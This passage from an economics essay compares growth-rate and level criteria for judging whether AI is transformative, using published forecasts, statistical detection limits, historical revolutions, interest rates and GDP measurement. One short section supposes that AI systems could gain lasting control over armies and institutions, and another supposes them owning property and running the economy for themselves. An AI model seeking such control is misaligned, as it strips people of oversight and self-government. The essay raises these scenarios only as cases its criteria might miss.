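Official forecasts are mostly closer to Acemoglu's. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* lists annual boosts of 0.2 points from IMF economists and 0.4 to 1.3 points from OECD economists. Goldman Sachs projects that AI will add 1.5 points a year to American labor productivity growth for ten years after widespread adoption. Even if that boost never faded,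 output would take about 158 years to reach ten times the baseline.

Goldman projects a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, which is easy to confuse with the total gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 in Arnon's Penn Wharton projection. Korinek and colleagues group the two projections together, but Arnon's total gain by 2035 is only about a tenth of Goldman's.

### Scenarios up to 2030

The three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, published by the Anthropic Institute, assume different speeds of automation. In each, the share of tasks affected is the share that AI can affect multiplied by how widely people use it for them. By 2030, this is 4 percent of all tasks in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. AI raises productivity on those tasks by about 35 percent in the modest scenario, 57 percent in the substantial one and more than 100 percent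 in the extreme one.

American GDP growth in 2030 is then 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent, compared with 2 percent without AI. GDP is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent above the baseline. The modest scenario's gain equals about ten months of ordinary growth. The substantial scenario's growth rate would exceed the 4.7 percent reached in the best year of the 1990s dot-com boom.

The extreme scenario would be unprecedented, but its growth is only about half the 30 percent threshold. It passes Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's productivity threshold in at least one year, 2030, when TFP grows by 7.3 percent, compared with 1 percent without AI. In the substantial scenario, TFP grows by 2.3 percent, which is below the productivity threshold.

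Korinek and colleagues do not project growth beyond 2030, largely because their model leaves out advances in robotics. In the extreme scenario, AI's effect on research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, so almost all of the extra output comes from using AI in existing tasks. This suggests that the fast growth is a temporary rise to a higher level of output, unless AI moves on to physical work or speeds up research much more than the model allows. If growth did continue at 15.4 percent, output would reach ten times the baseline around 2045.

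The size of the jump also depends on how quickly companies can build data centers and other capital. If they could add as much as they wanted without raising the cost of capital, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 43 percent above the baseline. If capital were much harder to add than Korinek and colleagues assume, the gain would be 21 percent.

They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. When they ran the answers through their model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the baseline in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Almost a third of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks suited to it.

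Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh had already modeled a more complete transition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and better technology lets machines take over increasingly complex ones. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually do everything. They simulate two scenarios in which this happens, one within 20 years and the other within five. Output can then grow through investment in machines alone. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, people keep working and wages may rise forever.

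### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti's projection is the most informative about growth after the initial rise because it covers almost two centuries. In their model, part of output funds research, which improves machines, automates more tasks and raises output further. They calibrate this loop in two ways. One calibration assumes that machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in the past. The other applies the computer industry's figure of 9.5 points to the whole economy.

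If AI continues past patterns, growth speeds up very slowly. In the version of March 2026, it reaches 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Income per person is 3 percent above its old trend in 2040, 13 percent in 2060 and 35 percent in 2080. (These gains imply that growth reaches 2.5 percent by about 2060, somewhat earlier than the date in the text.)

Later growth depends on the last tasks. It explodes under full automation and falls toward 0.5 percent if people always keep 3 percent of tasks. If the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it, growth settles at

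g = Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly ideas, output and automation reinforce one another. With n at 1 percent and Φ at 0.95, growth is 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. The result is extremely sensitive to Φ. Growth would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90 and 32 percent if it were 0.97, and from 1 upward it would explode. No one can measure Φ that precisely.

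If the whole economy improves like computing, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent in 2040. Income is 2.4 times its old trend in 2040 and 7.4 times in 2050, and it becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Extending these figures suggests that income would pass ten times the trend around 2052, a few years before growth passed 30 percent, so the two criteria would give almost the same date.

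The two criteria would lead to different conclusions if people always kept 3 percent of tasks. The method that gave an 8.5-fold gain when people kept 5 percent of tasks gives an almost 18-fold gain at 3 percent. If the full gain came by 2060, output per person would be about ten times a baseline that had grown at 2 percent a year since 2023. Growth would then fall to 0.5 percent a year, and the baseline would begin to catch up. Of all the published simulations, this comes closest to a large jump in output followed by slower growth than before.

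Jones and Tonetti's projections have changed between versions. If past patterns continue, output in 2060 is 19 percent above trend in the January version, 13 percent in the March version, and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May. The fast simulation changed more. In the slides, growth in 2040 is 13 percent instead of 9.6 percent, and income in 2050 is about 23 times the trend instead of 7.4 times. The slow simulation is much less sensitive to such revisions over the next few decades.

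### The reply that automation will be faster

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even the fast simulation may be too slow, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He reads the calibration as implying that machines will not match people at general labor until the 2040s or later, whereas he expects this around 2030. He also objects that the data on automation end between 2017 and 2023, before AI had spread far enough to affect them. As evidence that the pace has changed, he cites measurements by the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI can complete. He expects that Jones and Tonetti's model would produce growth like his if it used his dates for automation.

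Coey argues that the model's structure is also out of date. It has a single stock of ideas, so better AI cannot speed up AI research in particular. It lacks digital workers, whose number could grow with investment and relieve the shortage of human labor. The calibration also assumes that the process of finding ideas will stay the same, although AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

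The objection about dates is strong for cognitive work, where AI has improved much faster than machines did in the historical data. It is less certain for physical work because capable robots also have to become cheap and numerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of expert forecasts also found that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. For example, two economists could agree that AI will do all cognitive work by 2030 and still disagree about whether output will rise by 20 percent or tenfold.

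### The projections side by side

For projections that give only extra growth, the growth rate in the table is that figure plus a baseline of 2 percent. Relative output is 1 on the baseline path. The output figures from Acemoglu and from Aghion and Bunel exclude any additional investment.

| Projection | Peak growth | Relative output | Growth afterwards | 30% growth? | Ten times baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
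| Acemoglu | Under 2.1% | Under 1.01 after ten years | Back to 2% | No | No |
| Arnon | 2.2% in 2032 | 1.015 in 2035, 1.037 in 2075 | 2.04% | No | No |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2.7% | 1.07 after ten years | Not projected | No | No |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% in 2030 | 1.02 in 2030 | Not projected | No | No |
| Same, substantial | 5.4% in 2030 | 1.08 in 2030 | Not projected | No | No |
| Same, extreme | 15.4% in 2030 | 1.32 in 2030 | Not projected | Not by 2030 | Not by 2030 |
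| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | 2.5% by 2075, still rising | 1.13 in 2060 | 0.5%, 19% or explosive | Not this century | Not this century |
| Same, whole economy like computing | 9.6% in 2040, still rising | 2.4 in 2040, 7.4 in 2050 | Explosive, or 0.5% if some tasks always need people | In the 2050s if growth explodes | In the early 2050s if growth explodes |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 | Not stated | Limited by energy and other resources | Yes | Not stated |

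The projections based on today's tools fail both criteria by a wide margin. Passing either one takes automation of most of the economy.

### Testing for a change in level or slope

Economists have a standard way to look for level effects and growth effects in past data. The econometrician Pierre Perron described it in 1989, in a paper on the Great Crash and the oil price shock. In simplified form, it fits a line to the logarithm of output and lets the line change at a chosen date:

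log Y(t) = a + b·t + c·S(t) + d·R(t) + e(t)

S is 0 before the date and 1 after it, so c measures a sudden shift in level. R counts the years since the date, so d measures a change in slope. The last term, e, contains booms, recessions and everything else.

The last term causes most of the difficulty. If the effects of booms and recessions fade, output returns to its trend and a lasting shift stands out, but if the effects are permanent, output can drift to a higher path by chance. Perron found that a single break in a steady trend could cause ordinary tests to indicate wrongly that every shock was permanent. When he allowed for a drop in level in 1929 and a slower trend after 1973, most of the American series he studied appeared to return to their trends.

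Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews later objected that Perron had chosen his dates after seeing the data. The evidence weakened when they estimated the date as part of the test. AI's effect would be harder to test than that of the 1929 crash because companies adopt AI over many years, and a gradual rise to a higher level looks like a change in slope until the rise ends.

A rough calculation shows how long the wait could be. Suppose growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and each year is independent of the last. The average over N years then has a standard error of 2/√N points. For extra growth of x points to exceed twice that error, economists need

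N = (4/x)²

years of data. Two extra points take four years to detect, half a point takes 64 years, and the extra 0.04 points in Arnon's projection would take 10,000. The extra 13 points in the extreme scenario would be obvious within a year. But that would only establish that growth was faster, and economists would still not know whether it would last. When AI has a small effect, noise hides it. When AI has a large effect, the missing evidence lies in the future.

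By the same calculation, the faster growth in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation would become statistically detectable only around 2080. Even then, nobody could tell from growth or income whether machines would eventually do everything. The simulation's three versions are indistinguishable for about 75 years, although one is heading for explosive growth and another for growth of 0.5 percent a year.

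### Growth figures for 2026

Recent figures do not yet distinguish the scenarios. American output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing, the rate was only 0.3 percent. Nonfarm output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the full year to that quarter, according to the headline of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The two nonfarm figures imply an annual rate of about 1.6 percent over the other three quarters. One strong quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and 2.1 percent is close to the average since the Second World War.

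These numbers are compatible with all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which differ little before 2028. Each scenario starts from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI can affect about 14 percent of tasks and people use it for about a tenth of the work within those tasks, or about 1.4 percent of all work. Tracking these two shares and the gain per task could distinguish the scenarios earlier than tracking GDP, since GDP responds only after all three measures have risen.

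### A similar dispute about temperature

Climate economists have argued for years over whether heat lowers the level of output or its growth rate. If a hot year only ruins that year's harvest, output recovers when the weather returns to normal, so growth depends on the change in temperature. If the heat also discourages investment or research, the lost growth does not come back, and growth depends on the temperature itself.

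In 2012, Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this difference to study countries over half a century. They found that a year one degree Celsius warmer reduced growth in poor countries by about 1.3 percentage points, with signs that the damage persisted. In 2021, Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton compared 800 versions of such models. Many predicted held-out data about equally well but implied very different effects on GDP in 2100. The models with level effects projected a loss from warming of around 1 to 3 percent of GDP. The best models with growth effects ranged from a loss of 84 percent to a gain of 359 percent.

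The same test could work for AI. If AI has only a level effect, growth depends on how fast its use is increasing and should fall back once use stops rising. If AI has a growth effect, growth should stay high as long as companies keep using it. Temperature rises and falls every year in every country, which gives economists thousands of small experiments, whereas AI use has only gone up. The test would become informative once adoption levels off, and in Arnon's projection adoption slows during the 2030s. Even then, continuing improvements in AI would complicate the test, because a company can keep using AI for the same tasks while the AI gets better.

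Economists could also compare industries or countries that adopt AI early with those that adopt it late. These comparisons would miss effects that spread to everyone, such as new medicines or better materials, and those are the effects most likely to keep growth high.

### What interest rates can reveal

Unlike output data, long-term interest rates reflect expectations about the future. If people expect to be much richer later, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish use surveys of expected inflation from many countries and find that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real (inflation-adjusted) rates.

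In the standard model, the real rate on a loan of T years is

r(T) = ρ + γ · log(C(T)/C(0)) / T

where C is consumption per person, ρ is people's impatience, and γ measures how much they dislike having uneven consumption over time. The formula contains only consumption now and at the end of the loan. A single long-term rate therefore reflects the expected level of consumption at one date, whatever path leads there.

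Comparing loans of different lengths provides the missing information. The table applies the formula to the earlier paths A and B, with ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1. It assumes that consumption grows at the same rate as output and that everyone knows the path in advance. The last column shows the rate people would agree on today for a loan from year 20 to year 30.

| Expected path | 10-year rate | 30-year rate | Rate for years 20 to 30 |
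|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2% growth | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Path A, tenfold jump over ten years | 26.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| Path B, lasting 4% growth | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Expecting path A would produce the same 30-year interest rate as expecting steady growth of about 10 percent for 30 years. The rate for years 20 to 30 would differ, because on path A it returns to normal. In principle, bond prices could therefore show whether investors expect a growth effect or a level effect before either happens.

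In practice, interest rates are a less clear signal. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that fear of human extinction would also raise rates, since people have no reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Government borrowing and the cost of building data centers can raise rates too. If most of the gains went to a small group, other people might expect little extra consumption and keep saving. Korinek and colleagues leave the link between growth and saving out of their current model, but they note that including it could raise the return to capital substantially above the 8.3 percent they find in the extreme scenario.

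In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took low long-term interest rates as evidence that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. This is evidence of what investors believed, and their beliefs about AI could be wrong.

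## Which criterion fits the agricultural and industrial revolutions?

Karnofsky's definition compares AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so an economic reading of it should count both as transformations. Whether the two criteria do so depends on what they measure and how much time they allow.

Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, compares estimates of world population and gives these typical figures, to which the table adds doubling times:

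| Period | Population growth per year | Time to double | People per square kilometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers, before 10,000 BCE | About 0% | No sustained growth | 0.1 |
| Farmers, 10,000 BCE to 1750 | 0.1% | 700 years | 0.6 |
| Since 1750 | 1% | 70 years | 20 |

The early figures are rough, and most are educated guesses based on older guesses. McEvedy and Jones, whose figures many later authors use, estimated the human population before 10,000 BCE partly from how densely gorillas live today.

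### From near zero to 2 percent

Before the Industrial Revolution, income per person hardly grew in the long run, so world output grew about as fast as population. Newberry puts this growth at 0.1 percent a year. World output now grows at about 3 percent, 30 times as fast, and another thirtyfold rise would mean 90 percent a year. However, growth just before 1750 was probably faster than 0.1 percent, since Newberry's range for farming societies extends to 0.5 percent. From 0.5 percent, growth rose only sixfold, and another sixfold rise would mean 18 percent a year. The 30 percent threshold assumes a tenfold rise, which lies between sixfold and thirtyfold, so it is a reasonable reading of "comparable to the Industrial Revolution". The Industrial Revolution would fail a fixed threshold of 30 percent, because world growth never came near that rate.

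Income per person also rose many times over. *From stagnation to sustained growth*, the popular background to the 2025 Nobel economics prize, puts growth in Britain and Sweden at around 1.5 percent a year over the past 200 years, enough to multiply income by about 20. Between 1300 and 1700, the two countries had almost no growth, even though windmills, heavy ploughs and the printing press were in use. If stagnation is the baseline, the Industrial Revolution easily meets a tenfold level criterion. But at 1.5 percent a year, a tenfold rise takes 155 years, so growth that began in 1820 would reach it around 1975.

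The change in the growth rate was also slow to become visible. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) use wages and population to estimate English productivity. They find no growth between 1250 and 1600, about 2 percent per decade (0.2 percent a year) from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade (0.5 percent a year) from 1810 to 1860. If growth varied from year to year by 2 percentage points, economists would need about 400 years of data to detect the first increase. Even now, estimates of when English growth began range from the 13th century to around 1800.

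England's Industrial Revolution would not clearly pass Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's threshold for productivity growth, which is 3 to 5 times the historical average. Productivity growth from 1810 to 1860 was 2.5 times its average over the previous two centuries. It was about seven times the average since 1250, so the result depends on how much of the earlier stagnation the historical average includes.

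During the Industrial Revolution, output growth rose more than productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the falling importance of land. Steam power let people produce energy without large amounts of land, so the fixed supply of land limited the economy less. AI could raise growth in a similar way by making human labor less essential, even if inventions arrived no faster.

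The change was even more gradual worldwide. In Trammell and Korinek's charts, American income per person since 1820 follows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale, while world income per person since 1500 curves upward as countries industrialize at different times. Sharp changes in individual countries can therefore look like a slow acceleration of the world economy.

### How population absorbs a gain

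The agricultural revolution, which began about 12,000 years ago, is harder to classify because population growth used up most of the gain in output. Thomas Malthus described the mechanism around 1800. Better farming raises output per person, and better-fed families have more surviving children. More workers then share the same land, and each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Income per person falls until births and deaths balance again.

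The simplest model in Bouscasse and colleagues expresses this as

w = (1 − α) · A · (Z/L)^α

where w is the wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers and α measures the importance of land. Suppose α is one half and a new crop doubles A. Wages double at first. As the population grows, wages fall, and they return to their old level once there are four times as many people. Total output has then risen fourfold and output per person has not changed.

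Under a level criterion, this would be a fourfold gain in total output but no lasting gain in consumption per person.

The adjustment can be slow. In England before industrialization, a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, according to Bouscasse and colleagues. After plague reduced the population, recovering half of the loss took more than a century. The population fell by half between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. By 1630, both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels.

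Early farming populations may have adjusted faster. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory in which these populations first grew by 1 to 2 percent a year, until deaths caught up with births. At those rates, a population quadruples in 70 to 140 years, so only a few generations would have had higher incomes.

### The height and health of early farmers

Estimates of prehistoric GDP cannot show whether farmers were richer than foragers. Newberry explains that one series assumes income stayed near subsistence before 1500, and another infers income from population size. Skeletons provide more direct evidence, because poor nutrition and disease in childhood make adults shorter.

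Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, studied 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. Early farmers were about 4 centimeters shorter than the foragers before them. Many of these farmers descended from migrants, so the difference could have been genetic. To account for this, the researchers used DNA from each skeleton to predict the person's height. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were still 3.8 centimeters shorter than foragers. Adjusting for ancestry as well reduced the gap to 2.8 centimeters, which could be due to chance. The sample included only 23 people from before farming.

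The pattern extends beyond Europe. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declines in height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In some regions, height stayed about the same or increased. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the usual decline to a greater risk of famine, a narrower range of nutrients and more infections in permanent settlements.

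Shorter people did not necessarily eat less. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that early farmers in the central Mediterranean may have used more energy to fight disease and have children, leaving less for growth. But none of the evidence suggests that consumption per person rose several times over. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, also describe a gradual recovery in height over 6,000 years in Central and Southeast Europe. For thousands of years, then, the agricultural revolution fails a criterion based on the level of consumption per person.

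### Whether farming raised growth for good

Farming allowed far more people to live on the same land, but archaeologists disagree about whether it caused a lasting rise in the growth rate. A genetic study that Newberry cites found that populations grew five times as fast with farming as in earlier expansions of foragers.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found no lasting difference in population growth between foragers in North America and European societies that were adopting agriculture. They used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of population, since larger populations leave more material that archaeologists can date. From 7,900 dates, they estimate that the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.04 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago,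 which doubles a population every 1,700 years. The European societies grew at about the same rate. However, people had settled the Americas fairly recently, so foragers there may have had more room to expand than foragers elsewhere.

Newberry's population densities for the farming period also imply slow growth. They range from 0.03 to 6 people per square kilometer. If these are the values at the start and end of the period, population rose 200-fold in 11,750 years, or about 0.045 percent a year. His typical rate of 0.1 percent probably describes the later part of the period better than the whole.

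Farming seems to have caused a burst of population growth in individual regions. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) examined skeletons from 101 cemeteries and calculated what share of people who lived to at least five had died before 20. A larger share is a sign of higher birth rates. The typical share was 16 percent before farming and 27 percent after it. It rose for about 720 years after farming arrived, then stayed fairly steady for almost 1,000 years. Radiocarbon dates from 24 regions show a boom followed by a general collapse within centuries.

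These findings are compatible. Zahid and colleagues allow for a temporary burst of population growth when people adopted farming, as long as growth later returned to its usual rate. Farming may therefore have had a level effect on local populations. World population could still have grown for thousands of years as farming spread from region to region, much as Guyana's output grew with each new oil vessel.

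Farming meets a growth-rate criterion that requires only a brief increase, since 1 percent a year is 25 times 0.04 percent. It also meets a criterion that compares growth in the farming era with the near-zero growth of earlier foragers. It may fail a criterion that requires a lasting increase over the growth rate of foragers living at the same time.

### 150 years at 2 percent

American income per person has grown almost 20-fold in 150 years, but as Jones pointed out, its growth rate stayed at about 2 percent a year despite electricity, engines and computers. By a growth-rate criterion, then, none of these technologies was transformative.

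Growth did speed up for shorter periods. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, notes that American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate during the boom from 1995 to 2004. An extra 1.5 points a year for about ten years raises output per hour by around 15 percent. That gain is useful but far too small and slow to meet a demanding version of either criterion.

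A level criterion doesn't automatically make each invention transformative either. Suppose four equally important technologies produced the entire rise in income, which was almost twentyfold. Each would have multiplied income by about 2.1. Together, they would pass a tenfold threshold, but none would pass it alone. This division is artificial, because technologies depend on each other, as computers do on electricity.

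If these inventions kept growth from slowing as ideas became harder to find, they mattered more than the steady growth rate suggests. The table compares actual income after 150 years with what it would have been at slower growth rates.

| Growth without the inventions | Actual income relative to that path |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1 |
| 1.5% | 2.1 times |
| 1% | 4.4 times |
| 0.5% | 9.2 times |
| 0% | 19.5 times |

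If growth would have fallen to 1 percent without the inventions, they doubled the growth rate and made people more than four times as rich as they would otherwise have been. The inventions meet a tenfold criterion for the level of output only if growth would have fallen below about 0.45 percent without them, and a criterion of a tenfold increase in the growth rate over the baseline only if it would have fallen below 0.2 percent.

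Both criteria therefore depend on a path that nobody can observe. A growth-rate criterion can avoid this by using only published growth figures, but it then misses any technology that replaces a fading source of growth.

A slowdown is more plausible if all of the inventions had been missing than if only one had. Without electric motors, engineers would have put more effort into steam and gas engines, and some of the gains from electricity would have come anyway. Similarly, the value of AI depends on what researchers and companies would have developed in its place.

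### The case for the growth-rate criterion

A rise in the growth rate can indicate that the process behind growth has changed. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, distinguishes knowledge of why something works from practical instructions for doing it. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors often had instructions without explanations, so they struggled to improve their inventions. Later, science and practical work began to help each other. For example, research on atmospheric pressure and vacuums helped engineers improve the steam engine. According to the Nobel Prize background, isolated inventions gave way to a continuous flow.

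On this account, electricity and computers are products of the Industrial Revolution. That would explain why they did not change the growth rate, since growth of 2 percent already depended on a steady supply of such inventions. AI would be comparable to the Industrial Revolution if it changed how inventions come about, and to electricity if it were one more invention.

A new process can also be important long before its cumulative effect is large. English productivity grew by about 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800, for a total rise of only about 50 percent. A tenfold level criterion would not have been met in 1800, although growth was about to make the country many times richer. The growth rate would have been a better indicator, at least with good enough data.

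Many historical increases in income did not last. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, describes "efflorescences", periods of growth that ended within a few generations when war, epidemics or natural disasters erased the progress. Survivors of the Black Death and their descendants earned much higher wages, but the wages of 1450 are not used as a benchmark for AI.

This last argument is weaker for modern economies. Much of the gain after the Black Death disappeared because the population recovered. People in today's rich countries, however, do not generally have more children as their income rises. If AI made them ten times as rich, population growth would be unlikely to cancel the gain. The historical record may therefore make one-time jumps look less important than they would be now.

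### The case for the level criterion

Living standards depend on the level of income, and a change in the growth rate may make little difference to them. English productivity was already growing in the 18th century, but real wages stagnated until after 1800, a period economists call Engels' Pause. A common explanation is that owners of capital received most of the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the pause to rapid population growth. In their simple model, wage growth equals productivity growth minus α times population growth. If α is one half, productivity growth of 0.5 percent and population growth of 1 percent leave wages unchanged.

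Even without population growth, productivity growth of 0.5 percent a year would raise income by only 22 percent over a 40-year career, so the new growth regime would not make much difference to a worker's life. At 2 percent a year, income would more than double in the same time.

A large jump in output would be obvious. If AI raised output per person to ten times the baseline within ten years, the gain over the baseline would be about as large as the rise in American income since 1910. People who lived through that decade would probably still consider it transformative even if growth later returned to 2 percent.

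Large changes that arrive gradually can also meet a level criterion. Jones expects AI to have a much larger effect between 2015 and 2045 than the internet had between 1990 and 2020. He adds that effects can be large even if they take 30 years instead of five.

The main difficulty for the level criterion is that the agricultural revolution, one of the two events in the standard definition, doesn't qualify if the level is measured by consumption per person. Using total output avoids this problem, because a 200-fold increase in population raises output about 200-fold even if nobody gets richer. But total output would also count a world with ten times as many equally poor people as a tenfold success. The growth-rate criterion has a similar weakness when it uses total output.

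### Changes in power before changes in output

Both criteria can also miss a transformation that begins outside the economy. A government, a company or AI systems themselves could use advanced AI to gain lasting control over armies and institutions while output still followed its baseline path. A war for such control might decide who governs for generations, but it could make growth negative and leave output far below the baseline. Karnofsky's detailed definition allows for such cases.

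The change might show up in output later, since whoever gained control would probably want more resources. By then it could be too late to reverse, much as the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been settled by 1810 in Open Philanthropy's example. Anyone who wants to influence such a transition would need to watch what AI can do and who controls it, because growth rates and income may not show the change until decades after the important decisions.

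## Should the jump be measured in output, consumption or welfare?

AI could multiply the number of machines in an economy a thousandfold while consumption rose by only 50%. It could also make life far better while GDP grew more slowly than before. In cases like these, whether AI meets a growth-rate or level criterion depends on which quantity the criterion measures.

### Machines that outgrow consumer goods

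In the two-sector economy that Trammell and Korinek describe, machines build machines without human labor, but making consumer goods still requires workers. If capital grows by 30 percent a year and receives a third of income in the consumer industries, consumption grows by only 10 percent a year.

GDP includes both new machines and consumer goods, so its growth rate lies between theirs. If half of all machines build machines, and a machine earns the same in either sector, new machines make up a quarter of GDP. GDP then grows by 15 percent a year. In this economy, capital growth reaches the 30 percent threshold, while output and consumption growth fall well short.

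These figures assume that σ between machines and workers in the consumer industries is 1. With σ at 0.5, the gap is much wider. The stock of machines reaches 14 times its starting size after ten years and 1,000 times after 26. Consumption is 45 percent higher after ten years and can never rise more than 50 percent above its starting level, because making consumer goods still requires people. GDP does not explode either, because extra machines hardly increase the supply of consumer goods and the price of machines therefore collapses. By year ten, GDP growth has fallen from 15 percent to about 2 percent.

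The gap between output and consumption would grow much wider if someone kept buying machines for some purpose other than consumption. Suppose governments in an arms race spent half of GDP on robots whose number grew by 30 percent a year. GDP would grow by at least 15 percent a year and pass ten times its starting level within about 17 years, but consumption would rise by at most 50 percent. AI would then meet a tenfold criterion for output but not for consumption.

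### AI systems as consumers

GDP includes the food that workers eat, which national accounts classify as final consumption, but not the electricity that machines use up, which they classify as an intermediate input. A village of 100 farmers who eat everything they grow has a GDP equal to its harvest. If 100 robots run a power plant only to charge themselves, they add nothing to GDP.

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that whether AI workers' consumption counts matters for explosive growth. Doubling the human population could roughly double world output without making anyone richer, because there would be twice as many consumers. If the consumption of AI workers doesn't count, doubling their number has to raise output mainly by giving each person more. That may be harder, since people might not want a hundred times as much of what they already buy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even without new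 technology, raising everyone in most countries to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply GDP many times over.

If AI systems owned property and decided how to spend their money, world output would reflect their preferences as well as people's, and they might have no wish for human teachers or athletes. Human labor would then no longer limit measured output, even if people gained nothing. Total output could therefore pass any threshold in an economy that AI systems ran mostly for themselves. A criterion based on human consumption per person would exclude this case.

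### How statisticians link one year to the next

Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending and its quantity rises by 1 percent, it adds 0.2 percent to GDP. They update the weights as prices change and multiply the yearly results together, a method called chain-weighting.

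Fixed price weights would give absurd results over long periods. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines that someone turns the oceans into orange juice. Measured at the old price of orange juice, GDP would rise enormously, although the world would only have gained a lot of free juice. Updated weights would use the new price, which is almost zero, so further growth in the quantity of juice would hardly count.

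Chain-weighting gives a consistent measure of living standards only if everyone has the same preferences and divides spending in the same proportions whether rich or poor. Neither is true. A starving person, for example, spends a much larger share on food than a billionaire does.

Trammell illustrates the problem with an economy that at first produces only food, and produces 5 percent more of it each year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as before and music as well, so they are better off. But as food becomes plentiful, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent.

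Suppose music takes half of spending for 50 years. GDP then grows by 3 percent a year and reaches 4.4 times its starting level. Without music, it would have grown by 5 percent a year and reached 11.5 times its starting level. The economy without music appears 2.6 times as large, although both have the same amount of food. If all the musicians then retired, the two economies would produce the same things, but the one that once had music would still have the lower real GDP.

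Economists more often worry that GDP leaves out free products such as Wikipedia and web search. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free content would have raised American growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Better surveys could fill such gaps, but Trammell's problem would remain even with perfect data.

It also affects one of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations. They ask whether a taste for human-made services could prevent explosive growth, and find that output would still rise eightfold if people insisted on human labor for a quarter of tasks and σ were one third. Their formula assumes that everyone has the same preferences and that these do not change with income, which is the special case in which GDP tracks welfare exactly.

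### Ordinary growth after full automation

New goods could hold down GDP growth even if machines did all the work. If AI only produced more of today's goods, full automation would probably make GDP grow explosively. But AI would also invent new goods. If these improve more slowly than the old ones and people spend most of their money on them, GDP growth could end up higher or lower than before.

In one of Trammell's models, every good gets cheaper until it becomes free, each on a different date. Let i be the time left until a good becomes free, measured in centuries. People pay only for goods with i between 0 and 1. For each of these goods,

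quantity bought = −log i

share of spending = −4 · i · log i

growth of quantity = −1 / (i · log i)

The spending share times the growth rate is 4 for every good. GDP therefore grows by a constant 4 percent a year, even though the supply of each good eventually becomes unlimited. Output of a good that is about to become free grows extremely fast, but people spend almost nothing on it. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so readers spend their money on new books.

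He suspects that something similar helps explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, reaches a related result with a model in which inventors introduce the same number of new goods every year. Measured GDP can keep growing by a steady percentage without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods.

One reason to expect AI to add slow-growing goods is that researchers have less time for each good as the number of goods increases. If a fixed group of researchers can raise productivity by 5 percent a year when they all work on one good, then when they divide their time equally among n goods, productivity in each rises by 5/n percent a year. More variety can make people better off while lowering GDP growth.

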